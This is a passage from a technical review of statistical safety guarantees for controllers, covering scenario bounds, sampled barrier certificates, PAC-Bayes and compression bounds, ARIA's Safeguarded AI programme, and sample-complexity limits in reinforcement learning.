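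### The scenario bound

The sampled version relies on the scenario bound, which appeared earlier as a way to compare ε with δ. An engineer picks a certificate with d free parameters, draws N states independently from a chosen distribution, and finds the best parameters that satisfy the inequalities at all N. If each sampled state places a convex constraint on the parameters, then

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d)

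samples are enough to ensure, with confidence 1 − δ, that the inequalities fail on at most a fraction ε of states under the same distribution. (Papers on the scenario approach often write β for δ.)

With d = 50, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.000001, the bound is 200 × (13.8 + 50), or about 12,800 samples. The 50 parameters account for 10,000 of these. If the engineer had fixed the certificate before drawing any samples, 1,375 would be enough under the zero-failure rule. The bound requires the rest because the certificate is chosen to fit the samples.

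The parameter count d matters because a convex problem with d variables has at most d constraints whose individual removal would change the solution. Suppose one more state is drawn after the certificate has been fitted to N states. The certificate fails at the new state only if that state supplies one of these constraints in the problem with all N + 1 states. At most d states can do so, and each is equally likely to have been drawn last, so the average chance of failure is at most d/(N + 1), or 0.4 percent in the example above. The full bound is more demanding because it has to hold with confidence 1 − δ for the samples that the engineer actually drew.

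The convexity requirement excludes most ways of training a neural network, but a network's output is linear in the weights of its last layer. Kong and colleagues therefore train a certificate network in the ordinary way, then refit only its last layer with a linear program. The program maximizes the level c, with c and the last-layer weights as variables, subject to the inequalities that apply to each sampled state. The refit was essential because the ordinarily trained network violated at least one of these inequalities in every case.

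For the ten-variable system, with a million samples and δ = 10⁻⁹, Kong and colleagues reported an ε of 0.013 percent and a 99.9994 percent probability of reaching the goal safely. (The formula above gives an ε of about 0.017 percent for a network of that size.) They state that the probability holds only if the inequalities are also satisfied in the small region that ε allows for, and the samples cannot establish that.

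### Why 99 percent of states is not 99 percent of runs

Suppose an engineer samples positions of the car uniformly over the last 100 metres before the sign, and the barrier condition fails in a strip one metre wide. The condition holds at 99 percent of positions, but any car that reaches the sign has to drive through the strip. A closed loop steers the system toward some states rather than visiting states at random, and those may be the states where the certificate fails.

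Scattered violations are also a problem, because a run passes through many states and the chance of reaching a violation grows along the way, just as the chance of an overshoot grows over many stops. A car that reaches one may not crash, but the safety argument no longer covers that run.

In high dimensions, even a tiny ε allows this problem. The state space of Kong and colleagues' ten-variable system is a box 200 units wide in every direction. A corridor 50 units wide in nine directions, running the full length of the tenth, fills less than four millionths of the box, far less than 0.013 percent. The inequalities could therefore fail along an entire route from start to goal without contradicting the theorem. The guarantee does not exclude this pattern, although a smooth function is unlikely to fail in exactly this way.

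The starting set is even smaller, about one ten-trillionth of the box, so uniform sampling would almost never hit it. Kong and colleagues draw 10 percent of their samples from each of the starting, goal and unsafe sets, and the remaining 70 percent from everywhere else. Other sampling distributions would also be valid, but ε would mean something different under each.

One remedy is to limit how fast the certificate and the system can change from one state to the next. An inequality that holds with enough margin at every sample then also holds between samples. But the samples must lie close together everywhere, so their number grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which removes the main advantage of sampling.

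### One-step guarantees

Three papers by overlapping groups of researchers take a different approach, and those that assume more about the system obtain longer guarantees. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assumes the least. The engineer doesn't know the equations of motion or the distribution of the disturbances, and only observes pairs of consecutive states.

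With confidence 1 − δ, if the procedure accepts, then for at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the states in the safe set, the next state is also safe with probability at least 1 − α₂. The number of pairs needed is

N ≥ (2/(α₁α₂))(ln(1/δ) + m + 1)

where m is the number of coefficients in the barrier function. The product α₁α₂ appears because the scenario bound controls one combined failure rate, over states and disturbances together. If more than a fraction α₁ of states each failed with probability above α₂, the combined rate would exceed α₁α₂.

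With both fractions at 5 percent and δ at one in a million, a system with two state variables needed 15,053 pairs. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula, but the number of coefficients in the experiments' barrier functions doubled with each added variable. A seven-variable system needed 114,253 pairs.

An engineer who can reset the system to a given state can observe several successors of that state. For the two-variable system, this reduced the number of distinct states to 3,764 but required 45 transitions from each, about eleven times as many transitions in total. This approach is practical in a simulator, where resetting is easy, but much less practical on a road.

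This result does not guarantee that a whole run is safe. The exceptional 5 percent is a share of the safe set's volume, and a run may spend far more than 5 percent of its time in that part. Wu and colleagues propose applying the guarantee again at each step during operation, but they acknowledge that this does not make every trajectory safe.

Statements that nest one probability inside another are also easy to get wrong. Wu and colleagues found an error in a 2020 theorem by a team that included two of them. The theorem gave a similar guarantee for continuous-time systems, but it used the same samples for both the inner and the outer probability, which invalidated the guarantee. In their own proof, Wu and colleagues use fresh disturbances for the inner probability.

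### Finite-time and infinite-time guarantees

The finite-time method of Wu and colleagues closes the gap by sampling disturbances instead of states. The engineer has to know the equations of motion. The method looks for a function h that is zero or negative outside the safe set and satisfies

h(next state) ≥ γ h(current state)

with γ between 0 and 1, at every state in the safe set, for each of M sampled disturbances. Wherever h is positive it remains positive at the next step, so the system stays within the region where h > 0.

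Since the inequality holds at every state, it does not matter where the controller steers the system. The only uncertainty is the next disturbance, which comes from the distribution the engineer sampled. A new disturbance breaks the inequality with probability at most ε, wherever the system is, so a run stays safe for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. The scenario bound, with d set to the number of coefficients in h, gives the required M.

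If the equations and h are polynomials, a solver can sometimes prove the inequality for every state without the exhaustive verification this normally requires. The solver tries to rewrite the difference between the two sides of the inequality as a sum of squares, plus terms that account for the limits of the safe set. A sum of squares is never negative, so if the solver succeeds, the inequality holds for all states.

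On a two-variable example, the method certified 65 percent of the safe region with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, which guarantees five safe steps with probability 95.1 percent. A worst-case method that allowed for every possible disturbance certified only 45 percent of the region, but its guarantee holds for all time. For a jet-engine model with strong disturbances, neither method found a certificate, even when Wu and colleagues allowed an ε of 0.99. A variant that requires the barrier condition only on average produced bounds for that model, but its confidence level applies to each state separately, so the one-step bounds do not combine into a bound for a longer run.

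The factor (1 − ε)^k limits how long the guarantee stays useful. Guaranteeing 99 percent safety over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001. The two-variable example would then need about 4.4 million disturbance samples, each of which adds a constraint to the optimisation. With about 4,400 samples, the computation took almost eight minutes.

The infinite-time method of Wu and colleagues avoids this decay by using samples only until the system enters its robust invariant set. A second function h, this time with γ greater than 1, guides the system there. Outside the set, h must grow by at least a factor of γ at each step, but it can never exceed a maximum H. If h starts at 1, γ is 2 and H is 10, h can go through 2, 4 and 8 but cannot reach 16, so the system must have entered the set by the fourth step. Only those four steps depend on sampled disturbances, so the probability of staying safe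 forever is at least (1 − ε)⁴.

In one example with ε = 0.03, the invariant set covered 10 percent of the safe region and the method certified 87 percent. From one starting state, the method guaranteed safety forever with probability 94 percent, while the finite-time bound dropped below 5 percent after 100 steps. The guarantee is weaker for states that need more steps to reach the invariant set: 86 percent for states within five steps and 63 percent for states within fifteen.

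Wu and colleagues tested the method on nine systems. In all of them, the region with at least an 80 percent probability of permanent safety was larger than the region that worst-case methods could certify. The gain was modest for the largest system, which has six variables. There, the method covered 19 percent of the safe region at the 80 percent level, compared with 6.5 percent for the worst-case methods.

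Both methods assume that each disturbance is independent of the last and comes from one fixed distribution. Wind violates this assumption over short intervals, because a gust will probably still be blowing a tenth of a second later. An engineer can treat the wind speed as another state variable and its random changes as the disturbance, but that requires a trustworthy equation for wind. In the infinite-time method, a single disturbance outside the assumed range could also push the system out of the invariant set, and neither ε nor δ accounts for this.

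### Polynomial surrogates for neural controllers

A closed loop with a neural controller is rarely a polynomial system, so sum-of-squares proofs do not apply to it directly. A polynomial surrogate is one way around this. The engineer samples N states, records the controller's command π(x) at each, and looks for a polynomial p and the smallest error e such that

|π(x) − p(x)| ≤ e

at every sampled state. This is a linear program in e and the coefficients of p, so the scenario bound applies. A polynomial of degree four in six state variables has 210 coefficients, which makes 211 free parameters with e. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.000001, the engineer needs about 45,000 samples. These are cheap, because each one only requires evaluating the network once, with no simulation.

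The engineer then replaces the controller with p(x) + w, where w is an unknown error between −e and e, and proves the system safe for every such w. The proof is sound for this surrogate, but the sampling shows only that the real controller stays within e of the polynomial on 99 percent of states. Again, a guarantee about most states does not give one about most runs, because the remaining 1 percent could be the states where the car has to brake.

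The engineer can fix this by sampling runs. Once p and e are settled, they simulate 1,375 new fixed-length runs of the real closed loop and check that the error never exceeds e. By the zero-failure rule, at least 99 percent of future runs of that length then stay within the error limit throughout, and the safety proof covers those runs. The same 1,375 runs could have tested the safety specification directly. As with Krasowski and colleagues' tubes, the extra work is worthwhile when the engineer expects the specification to change.

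One can also bound the difference between the network and the polynomial over small cells, which makes the whole argument sound. The number of cells again grows with the number of variables, but only the controller has to be checked, not the behaviour of the entire closed loop.

### A bet on small checkers

The difference between finding a certificate and checking one is central to a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Ammann (2026) argues in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current thesis, that AI can now produce software and designs much faster than people can verify them. The programme funds tools that AI agents can use to build mathematical models, specifications and proofs. It also funds trials of those tools in areas such as cybersecurity and the control of physical infrastructure. The programme began in mid-2024 and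 runs until the end of 2027.

The original thesis, from early 2024, was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement less likely, and the programme had shifted toward making society more resilient. It had also moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to the verification tools, because AI had advanced faster than expected.

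Ammann doubts that anyone can find a conventional proof that, for example, a neural network controlling a power grid keeps it stable. The thesis instead proposes using neural certificates, which are learned functions related to Lyapunov functions. AI handles the difficult search for a certificate, and a small trusted program checks it. ARIA's planned software would store each certificate with the model it refers to and return counterexamples to the AI agents when a check fails.

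Kong and colleagues' exhaustive results lend this some support. Most of the 32 hours for the five-variable system went into training, which evaluates the cells repeatedly. Someone who receives the finished network and its list of 342,208 cells needs to evaluate each cell only once, with a fairly short program. The obstacle is the number of cells, which grew more than fivefold with each added variable. Even at a fivefold rate, a ten-variable system would need about a billion cells, and a power grid has far more than ten variables.

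Sampling keeps the checker small however large the problem is. Given a finished certificate, a regulator can draw 1,375 fresh states and evaluate the inequalities at each. If they all hold, the regulator can conclude that the inequalities hold on at least 99 percent of states, with a confidence error of one in a million. The regulator does not have to trust the AI that found the certificate or the data behind it. But this check covers individual states, not whole runs, so it cannot replace the proof over all states that the finite-time and infinite-time methods require.

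Every version of the check also assumes that the system model is correct. Ammann expects that as proof search improves, trust will depend more on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine closely. The programme therefore also funds both tools that help people find hidden assumptions and monitors that compare incoming observations with the model while the system runs.

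## Bounds for controllers chosen from training data

The zero-failure rule applies to a controller that the engineer fixed before drawing the test runs. A trained controller doesn't meet this condition on its training runs, because the training algorithm chose it for doing well on them. In an extreme case, a controller could store 688 training approaches to stop signs, brake correctly on each of them, and never brake on any other approach.

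Selection causes the same problem even when no controller memorises anything. A controller that fails 1 percent of the time has about a one in a thousand chance of passing all 688 runs, so an engineer who picks the best record among many candidates is likely to choose one that was lucky. A bound for a trained controller therefore has to cover every controller that training could have produced.

### Counting the candidates

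Let H be the set of controllers that training could produce, which the engineer must fix before seeing the data, and let |H| be their number. As in the zero-failure rule, a controller with a failure rate above ε has a clean record over m runs with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The union bound says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. So the probability that H contains any controller this bad with a clean record is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

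m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many runs, every controller in H that had no failures in them has a failure rate of at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. This includes the controller that training selected, regardless of how it was selected.

The bound requires many training runs even for a tiny neural network. A network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each can take 2^32000 forms, a number whose natural logarithm is about 22,181. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the engineer needs about 2.2 million failure-free training runs, compared with 688 for a controller fixed in advance. Each weight adds about 2,200 runs. Rounding the weights to 8 bits reduces the total to about 555,000. If the network fails on some training runs, a version of the bound based on Hoeffding's inequality still applies, but it requires about 111 million runs to guarantee that the true failure rate exceeds the training failure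 rate by at most one percentage point.

These numbers are so large partly because the union bound adds up each bad controller's probability of looking good on the training data by luck, as if no two could be lucky on the same data. Two networks that differ only in the last bit of one weight behave almost identically and fail on the same runs, but the bound still counts them separately.

An engineer who favours one candidate can divide δ unequally among the controllers, as long as the shares are assigned before seeing the data. The Occam's razor bound gives each controller h a share Q(h) of δ, with the shares adding up to at most 1, and replaces ln|H| with ln(1/Q(h)). *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) describes it as the tightest bound of its type. A simple braking rule with a 1 percent share needs only about 1,150 clean runs, even if H also contains every 1,000-weight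 network.

If the weights can be any real numbers, H is infinite, and a bound based on the number of controllers no longer works. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the flexibility of such a class. It is the largest number of environments for which every pattern of passes and failures is produced by some controller in the class. Suppose each controller starts braking at a fixed distance c from the sign, and each road requires a certain stopping distance. No choice of c passes on a road that needs 40 metres and fails on one that needs 30, so this class has VC dimension 1. The number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, which for common network designs is at least comparable to the number of weights. A large network often has more weights than training runs, and the bound on its failure rate then exceeds 100 percent. The bound also uses the VC dimension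 of the whole class, so it is no tighter when training finds a simple solution.

### PAC-Bayes control

PAC-Bayes bounds, which McAllester developed in the late 1990s, replace the number of candidates with a measure of how far the data narrowed the choice. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied them to robots with cameras or depth sensors and complicated dynamics. In their work an environment is anything outside the robot that affects a run, such as an obstacle field, gusts of wind or an object to grasp. Environments come independently from one unknown distribution, and each policy has a cost between 0 and 1 in each environment, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The method has four steps:

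1. Before seeing any data, the engineer chooses a prior P₀, which is a probability distribution over policies.
2. The engineer draws N training environments and computes the costs of policies in them, usually by simulation.
3. The engineer chooses a posterior P, a second distribution that favours policies with low costs.
4. In a new environment, the robot draws a policy from P and follows it.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the training environments,

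C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

C(P) is the expected cost in new environments and Ĉ(P) is the average cost in the training environments, both averaged over policies drawn from P. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖P₀) is the sum of P(π) ln(P(π)/P₀(π)) over all policies π. It is zero if the posterior P equals the prior P₀ and grows as they become more different. The bound holds for every posterior simultaneously, so the engineer can search for the one that minimizes the right-hand side. The bound still holds with a bad prior, but the divergence is larger.

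For the same 1,000-weight network, let the prior be uniform over all 2^32000 versions. If the posterior puts all its probability on one version, the divergence is ln|H|, or 22,181. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 3.3, which is useless for a cost that cannot exceed 1. If instead one version in a thousand works well and the posterior is uniform over those versions, the divergence is only ln 1,000, about 6.9, and the square root falls to 0.09. The bound is therefore informative for large networks when many settings of the weights work about equally well.

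For a finite list of policies, Majumdar and colleagues found the best posterior by convex optimisation. For neural networks, they gave each trainable weight a normal distribution and adjusted the means and variances by gradient descent. They trained on a smooth substitute for the cost, then used a tighter form of the bound to compute the final guarantee from actual successes and failures. All the guarantees below hold with 99 percent confidence.

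| Task and policies | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Observed success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground robot, 50 policies | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Ground robot, 50 policies | 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| Ground robot, 50 policies | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| Ground robot, 50 policies | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Ground robot, policies with 10 adjustable parameters | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
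| Robot arm, neural network | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Drone, 100 policies | 1,000 | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

The simulated ground robot drove at a fixed speed among 20 to 40 cylinders and steered away from those its depth sensor showed were close. Majumdar and colleagues estimated its true success rate from 100,000 new environments. With 50 policies to choose from, a hundred times more training data hardly changed how well the robot drove but narrowed the gap between guaranteed and actual success from nine percentage points to about one. Allowing ten adjustable parameters improved the driving slightly but weakened the guarantee.

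The simulated arm had to grasp objects it had not seen before. The network succeeded on 82 percent of them when trained with the divergence term and about 78 percent when trained without it. The term seems to have reduced overfitting, although a difference of four points on 1,000 objects is modest evidence.

The drone's training environments were simulated, and its 20 flights took place in a netted area with real obstacles. A computer simulated the drone's depth sensor using obstacle positions from a motion-tracking system. The 18 successful flights are consistent with the guarantee but add little support for it, because on their own they show only that the success rate is at least 72 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

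Majumdar and colleagues also derived a version of the bound for new environments drawn from a different distribution than the training ones, provided that the divergence between the two is below a known limit. They trained the ground robot on smaller obstacles than it would later meet. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3 percent and the observed rate was 91.8 percent. More data cannot close this gap entirely, because the allowance for the change in distribution does not shrink as N grows. The limit on the divergence also has to be justified, and in this experiment it followed from the known distributions of obstacle sizes.

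### From a distribution of policies to one controller

The 2018 bound applies to an average over policies. An average failure rate of 10 percent could mean that every policy fails in a tenth of environments, or that a tenth of the policies fail in every environment. The difference matters to a manufacturer who draws one policy and installs it in every car.

Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, use a bound for a single controller θ drawn from the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the data and the draw,

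C(θ) ≤ Ĉ(θ) + (1/λ)[ln(P(θ)/P₀(θ)) + ln(1/δ)] + λM²/(8N)

where M is the largest possible cost and λ is a positive number that sets how strongly the data outweigh the prior. The best posterior on average multiplies each controller's prior probability by e^(−λĈ(θ)) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In this version δ also covers the risk of drawing a bad controller, and a whole fleet with the same controller shares that risk.

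Their networks also keep the closed loop stable with any weights, provided the system is already stable or a simpler controller has stabilised it. The controller uses known equations of motion to calculate the latest disturbance, then feeds it to a network whose structure guarantees that bounded disturbances produce bounded commands. The statistical bound therefore has to cover only performance.

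Costs in control often have no natural maximum, so Boroujeni and colleagues pass them through a function that levels off at M. As a result, a disastrous run counts as little worse than a bad one. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) explains that such caps suit control poorly because the worst possible controller determines the cap, whereas in classification the worst loss is one error.

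Luo, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, replace the cap on cost with a limit on the average squared cost. They calculate this limit from constants that describe how fast the state can grow in one step. They consider products from one production line, whose mass or friction varies from unit to unit, and do not require the equations of motion. An earlier paper, *A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems* (2026), gives a bound for a finite set of controllers on linear systems.

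On a simulated mobile robot, Luo and colleagues ran each of 100 candidate controllers ten times. The resulting posterior performed within 2 percent of the best controller for the robot's true parameters, which the method did not know. The guarantee was much weaker than this result, and they call it conservative. Their constants allow the robot's distance from its target to roughly triple at every step, or grow more than a billionfold in 20 steps, whereas a good controller shrinks the distance. For a stable system with one state variable, the bound did approach the true cost as the number of runs per controller rose to 10,000. The method also works with neural networks, but only by choosing among networks already trained on separate data. Their experiment used ten such networks.

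### Pick-to-Learn and compression

Compression bounds depend on the number of training runs needed to determine the controller, not on the size of the network. That number can be small, because a car that can handle a steep, wet approach may handle thousands of easier ones without further training. If the engineer can rebuild the finished controller from k of the N training runs, the other N − k runs are almost as good as a fresh test.

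The N − k runs that did not determine the controller are not quite as good as fresh test runs, because the engineer saw all N runs before choosing the k that did. The union bound can correct for this. For any fixed choice of k runs, the resulting controller does not depend on the others. If its failure rate exceeds ε, it passes the other N − k runs with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−k). There are C(N, k) possible choices, so the probability that any of them produces a controller that passes all the other runs despite a failure rate above ε is at most C(N, k)(1 − ε)^(N−k). The convex scenario bound also relies on compression, since at most d samples determine the solution of the convex program.

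Ordinary neural network training uses every run, so its result does not compress. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe a procedure that makes the result of any training algorithm compressible:

1. Start with an initial controller and an empty training set T.
2. Evaluate the controller on every run outside T.
3. If it meets the specification on all of them, stop.
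4. Otherwise, add the run with the worst violation to T, retrain on T, and return to step 2.

If T holds k runs at the end, the failure rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, where ε solves

Nε · P(X = k) = δ · P(X > k)

and X is the number of failures in N independent runs with failure rate ε. For N = 2,000 and δ = 0.001, a controller trained on 10 picked runs has a failure rate of at most 1.4 percent, and one trained on 50 has a rate of at most 4.2 percent. The simple union bound would give about 3.7 percent for 10 runs, after dividing δ among all possible values of k.

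The improvement comes from the preference property, under which deleting runs that the procedure never picked does not change which runs it picks. *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, 2026) proves that this property alone cannot give a better bound, by constructing a case in which the probability that the bound fails comes as close to δ as desired. Any further improvement would need additional facts about the training algorithm or the data.

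Paccagnan and colleagues compared Pick-to-Learn with PAC-Bayes on a system with one state variable, where failure meant exceeding a cost limit. With 128 disturbance sequences, the average bound on the failure rate was 29.4 percent for Pick-to-Learn and 35.3 percent for PAC-Bayes. The actual failure rates were 16.4 and 17.9 percent. They also obtained bounds for a neural controller that steers two robots through a narrow gap. The earlier PAC-Bayes study had reported no bounds for this task.

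In another experiment, a simulated drone had to reach a target in gusty wind without entering forbidden areas. The standard method builds a set of models that contains the true system with high confidence, then designs a controller for the worst model in the set. With 50 wind sequences, this method guaranteed a 38 percent chance of success on average. Pick-to-Learn guaranteed more than 64 percent with the same design method inside its loop. It could use a much smaller set of models because its guarantee does not require the set to contain the true system.

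*Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) points out that the original bound applies only if the final controller handles every run outside T correctly. When some failures are unavoidable, the procedure may keep adding runs to T until few remain outside it to support the guarantee. An extended version can stop earlier and counts each remaining failure as one more picked run. Repeated retraining also takes time, although each round can start from the previous network.

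### Training bounds and held-out tests

An alternative to these bounds is to train on some of the data and test on the rest. A held-out test needs no prior and no count of candidates, and the Clopper–Pearson calculation is exact. An outside assessor can run the test without knowing how the manufacturer trained the controller. To trust a PAC-Bayes bound, the assessor also has to know that the manufacturer chose the prior before looking at the data.

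Held-out tests often give tighter bounds too. After training on 1,000 environments, Majumdar and colleagues' ground robot had a failure rate guaranteed to be at most 12.1 percent. With only 100 training environments, its actual failure rate was about 8.7 percent. Testing that version on the other 900 environments would be expected to produce about 78 failures, which gives a bound of about 11 percent at the same confidence. Held-out testing, the simpler method, would probably have given a slightly better guarantee with no loss of performance.

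Holding out data for testing does more harm when data are scarce, so training bounds should have the advantage there. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, 2021) examined this case with datasets of around 30 points. In simple, controlled experiments, PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with a common type of test bound, but the sharpest test bounds still gave better guarantees.

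The best evidence for using all the data comes from Pick-to-Learn. Paccagnan and colleagues used 2,000 samples to estimate the region in which an oscillating system would end up. They compared regions with equally strong guarantees, so a smaller region is more useful. A typical Pick-to-Learn region had an area of 0.36, compared with 0.41 for both conformal prediction and a held-out test, even though they used the best of nine data splits for each of the other two methods. The gain is moderate, and a few extreme samples largely determine the answer in this problem.

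PAC-Bayes methods often split the data as well. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) reports an error bound of 2.79 percent for a handwritten-digit recognition network whose test error is about 2 percent. The network's developers built the prior from one part of the data and computed the bound on the other. Boroujeni and colleagues do the same to tighten their bounds. Unlike held-out test data, the second part can still influence the controller.

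A training bound can also guide learning, as the divergence term did for the robot arm, whereas a held-out test only evaluates the finished controller. An engineer with enough data can minimise a training bound to find the controller, then certify it on fresh runs. Pick-to-Learn is the stronger candidate when data are too scarce for a separate test and the controller can meet the specification on nearly every run.

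Both approaches still depend on i.i.d. sampling. The 2026 review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* describes the data-generating process as central to any meaningful guarantee of this kind. Such guarantees are harder to obtain when a controller learns by interaction, because its actions determine which data it collects next.

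## Finite-sample guarantees in reinforcement learning and their limits

A car that learns by trial and error finds out nothing about late braking if it always brakes early. Theorists therefore ask how many trials a reinforcement learner needs to find a policy close to the best possible one. They have good answers when rewards are discounted or added up over a fixed number of steps, but no number of trials can guarantee a near-optimal policy for an objective such as "never pass the stop sign" unless the engineer knows something more about the environment.

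### Counting bad steps

The standard criterion is PAC-MDP (probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes). *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2012) uses a version from Sham Kakade's doctoral thesis. The learner acts forever in an MDP with S states and A actions, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The value of a reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step it is delayed. The value of any policy is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

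A step is bad if the value of the learner's current policy, starting from the current state, is more than ε below that of the best policy. The learner is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of bad steps stays below a polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ).

This criterion limits how many bad steps occur, but not when they occur. A learner could drive well for a year and then make its remaining mistakes at an unfamiliar junction. An engineer who wants to install a fixed policy needs the version in *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where the learner decides when to stop collecting runs and returns a single policy with a PAC guarantee on its performance.

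### Optimism about untried actions

The R-max algorithm meets the criterion by being optimistic about actions it has rarely tried. Until it has tried an action in a given state m times, it assigns that state–action pair the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). After that, it uses the observed frequencies. At every step it takes the action that has the highest value in the resulting model.

Strehl and colleagues prove that algorithms of this kind work by looking a limited number of steps ahead. Rewards more than (1/(1 − γ)) ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) steps away add up to at most ε, so the proof can ignore them. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that is about 460 steps. Over this stretch, one of two things is true:

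- The learner will probably meet only well-tried pairs. Its model is accurate there and too generous everywhere else, so the policy that looks best in the model is close to the best in reality.
- The learner has a probability of at least ε(1 − γ) of reaching a pair with fewer than m tries. Each such visit adds to a count, and SAm visits fill all the counts, so this cannot go on indefinitely.

The theory requires far more tries than the algorithm seems to need. Strehl and colleagues tested R-max on a problem with seven states, in which the learner had to find the best of six gambles. It took 12,129 steps to collect a total reward of 15,000, compared with 9,213 for the optimal policy and 90,252 for random actions. The best setting of m, the number of times the learner tries an action in a state before relying on its estimates for that action, was 6. In the proof, m grows in proportion to S/(ε²(1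 − γ)⁴), where S is the number of states. For seven states, γ = 0.95 and ε = 1, this expression is already more than a million.

Optimism is also dangerous when the car learns on a road. R-max assumes that accelerating one metre before the sign is as good as any action could be until the car has tried it m times. The guarantee depends on the learner making such mistakes, so the learning has to happen in a simulator or with a safety filter like the one Oh and colleagues proposed.

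### The number of episodes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, consider learning in episodes of H steps, again with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Their algorithm, which is also optimistic, finds a policy within ε of the best after about

SAH³/ε²

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The confidence error δ appears only inside a logarithm.

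The factors have a rough explanation. The transition probabilities may differ at each of the H steps, so the learner has SAH separate distributions to estimate. With n samples from each, a typical error in the estimated future reward is H/√n. Errors from the H steps partly cancel, so their total is about √H × H/√n. Keeping this below ε requires about n = H³/ε² samples per distribution, or SAH⁴/ε² transitions in total. Each episode supplies H transitions, so the learner needs about SAH³/ε² episodes.

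Suppose the stop-sign car has 100 distance cells, 20 speeds and three actions, with episodes of 100 steps. For ε = 1, which is one percent of the highest possible total reward, the formula gives six billion episodes. Testing one finished controller took 688 runs regardless of the number of states, but a learner that must find a near-optimal policy needs data on every state and action that might matter.

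A better algorithm cannot reduce this number in general, because some MDPs require that many episodes, up to logarithmic factors, even if the learner can start a simulator in any state. Zhang and colleagues point out that many practical problems are much easier than these worst cases. Their result is still a large improvement on the previous analysis of nearly the same algorithm, which had an extra term that grows with S². For this car, that term would raise the total to about 126 billion.

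For discounted rewards, Strehl and colleagues gave a bound of about S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) steps. Lattimore and Hutter later proved upper and lower bounds that agree up to logarithmic factors in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012), although their upper bound assumes that each action leads to at most two possible next states.

A camera image has too many possible values for any bound that contains S to be useful. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys results that replace SA with a measure of the problem's structure. If rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, about d³H⁴/ε² episodes are enough. With 20 features and the car's H and ε, that is 800 billion episodes, but this number does not depend on the number of states. Steier warns against applying the bound to the features of an arbitrary deep network, because the linearity assumption then fails.

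Engineers who cannot let a car explore may train it on recorded driving instead. The number of samples needed then also depends on how well the recordings cover the states that a good policy would visit. If the recordings leave out some of those states entirely, adding more of the same kind does not help.

### Why "always" is out of reach

All these results concern rewards that effectively stop mattering after some number of steps. Yang and colleagues showed that this limit is essential for temporal-logic objectives, because a formula is PAC-learnable in an unknown environment only if a fixed number of steps can determine whether it holds. They use two small MDPs to explain why.

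Each MDP has a starting state g, a good state h and a bad state q. Two actions are available in g. In one MDP, action 1 leads to h with probability p and action 2 leads to q with probability p. In the other, the actions are swapped. Either action leaves the system in g with probability 1 − p. Once the system enters h or q, it stays there. The objective is to reach h eventually, and in both MDPs, repeating the right action until the system leaves g achieves this with probability 1.

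The learner doesn't know which MDP it is in. If it never sees a move out of g, its data look the same in both, and it can only guess. In N tries, the probability of seeing such a move is at most

1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 0.000001 and N = 10,000, this is about 1 percent, so the learner is guessing about 99 percent of the time. Mixing the two actions doesn't help. Any policy's success probabilities in the two MDPs add up to 1, so no policy can be within ε of the best in both if ε is below one half.

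From this, Yang and colleagues derive a minimum number of samples:

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

For δ = 0.001 and p = 0.000001, the learner needs at least 6.2 million samples. If p is a thousand times smaller, it needs at least 6.2 billion. An engineer who does not know p cannot choose a number of samples N that is certain to be large enough.

The formula is almost the same as the zero-failure rule, with p in place of ε. However, the engineer chooses ε, and a controller that fails less often than that is acceptable by definition, so a test is allowed to miss such failures. In an infinite run, no p is small enough to be acceptable, because even a one-in-a-billion chance per step eventually leads to q if the learner keeps choosing the wrong action.

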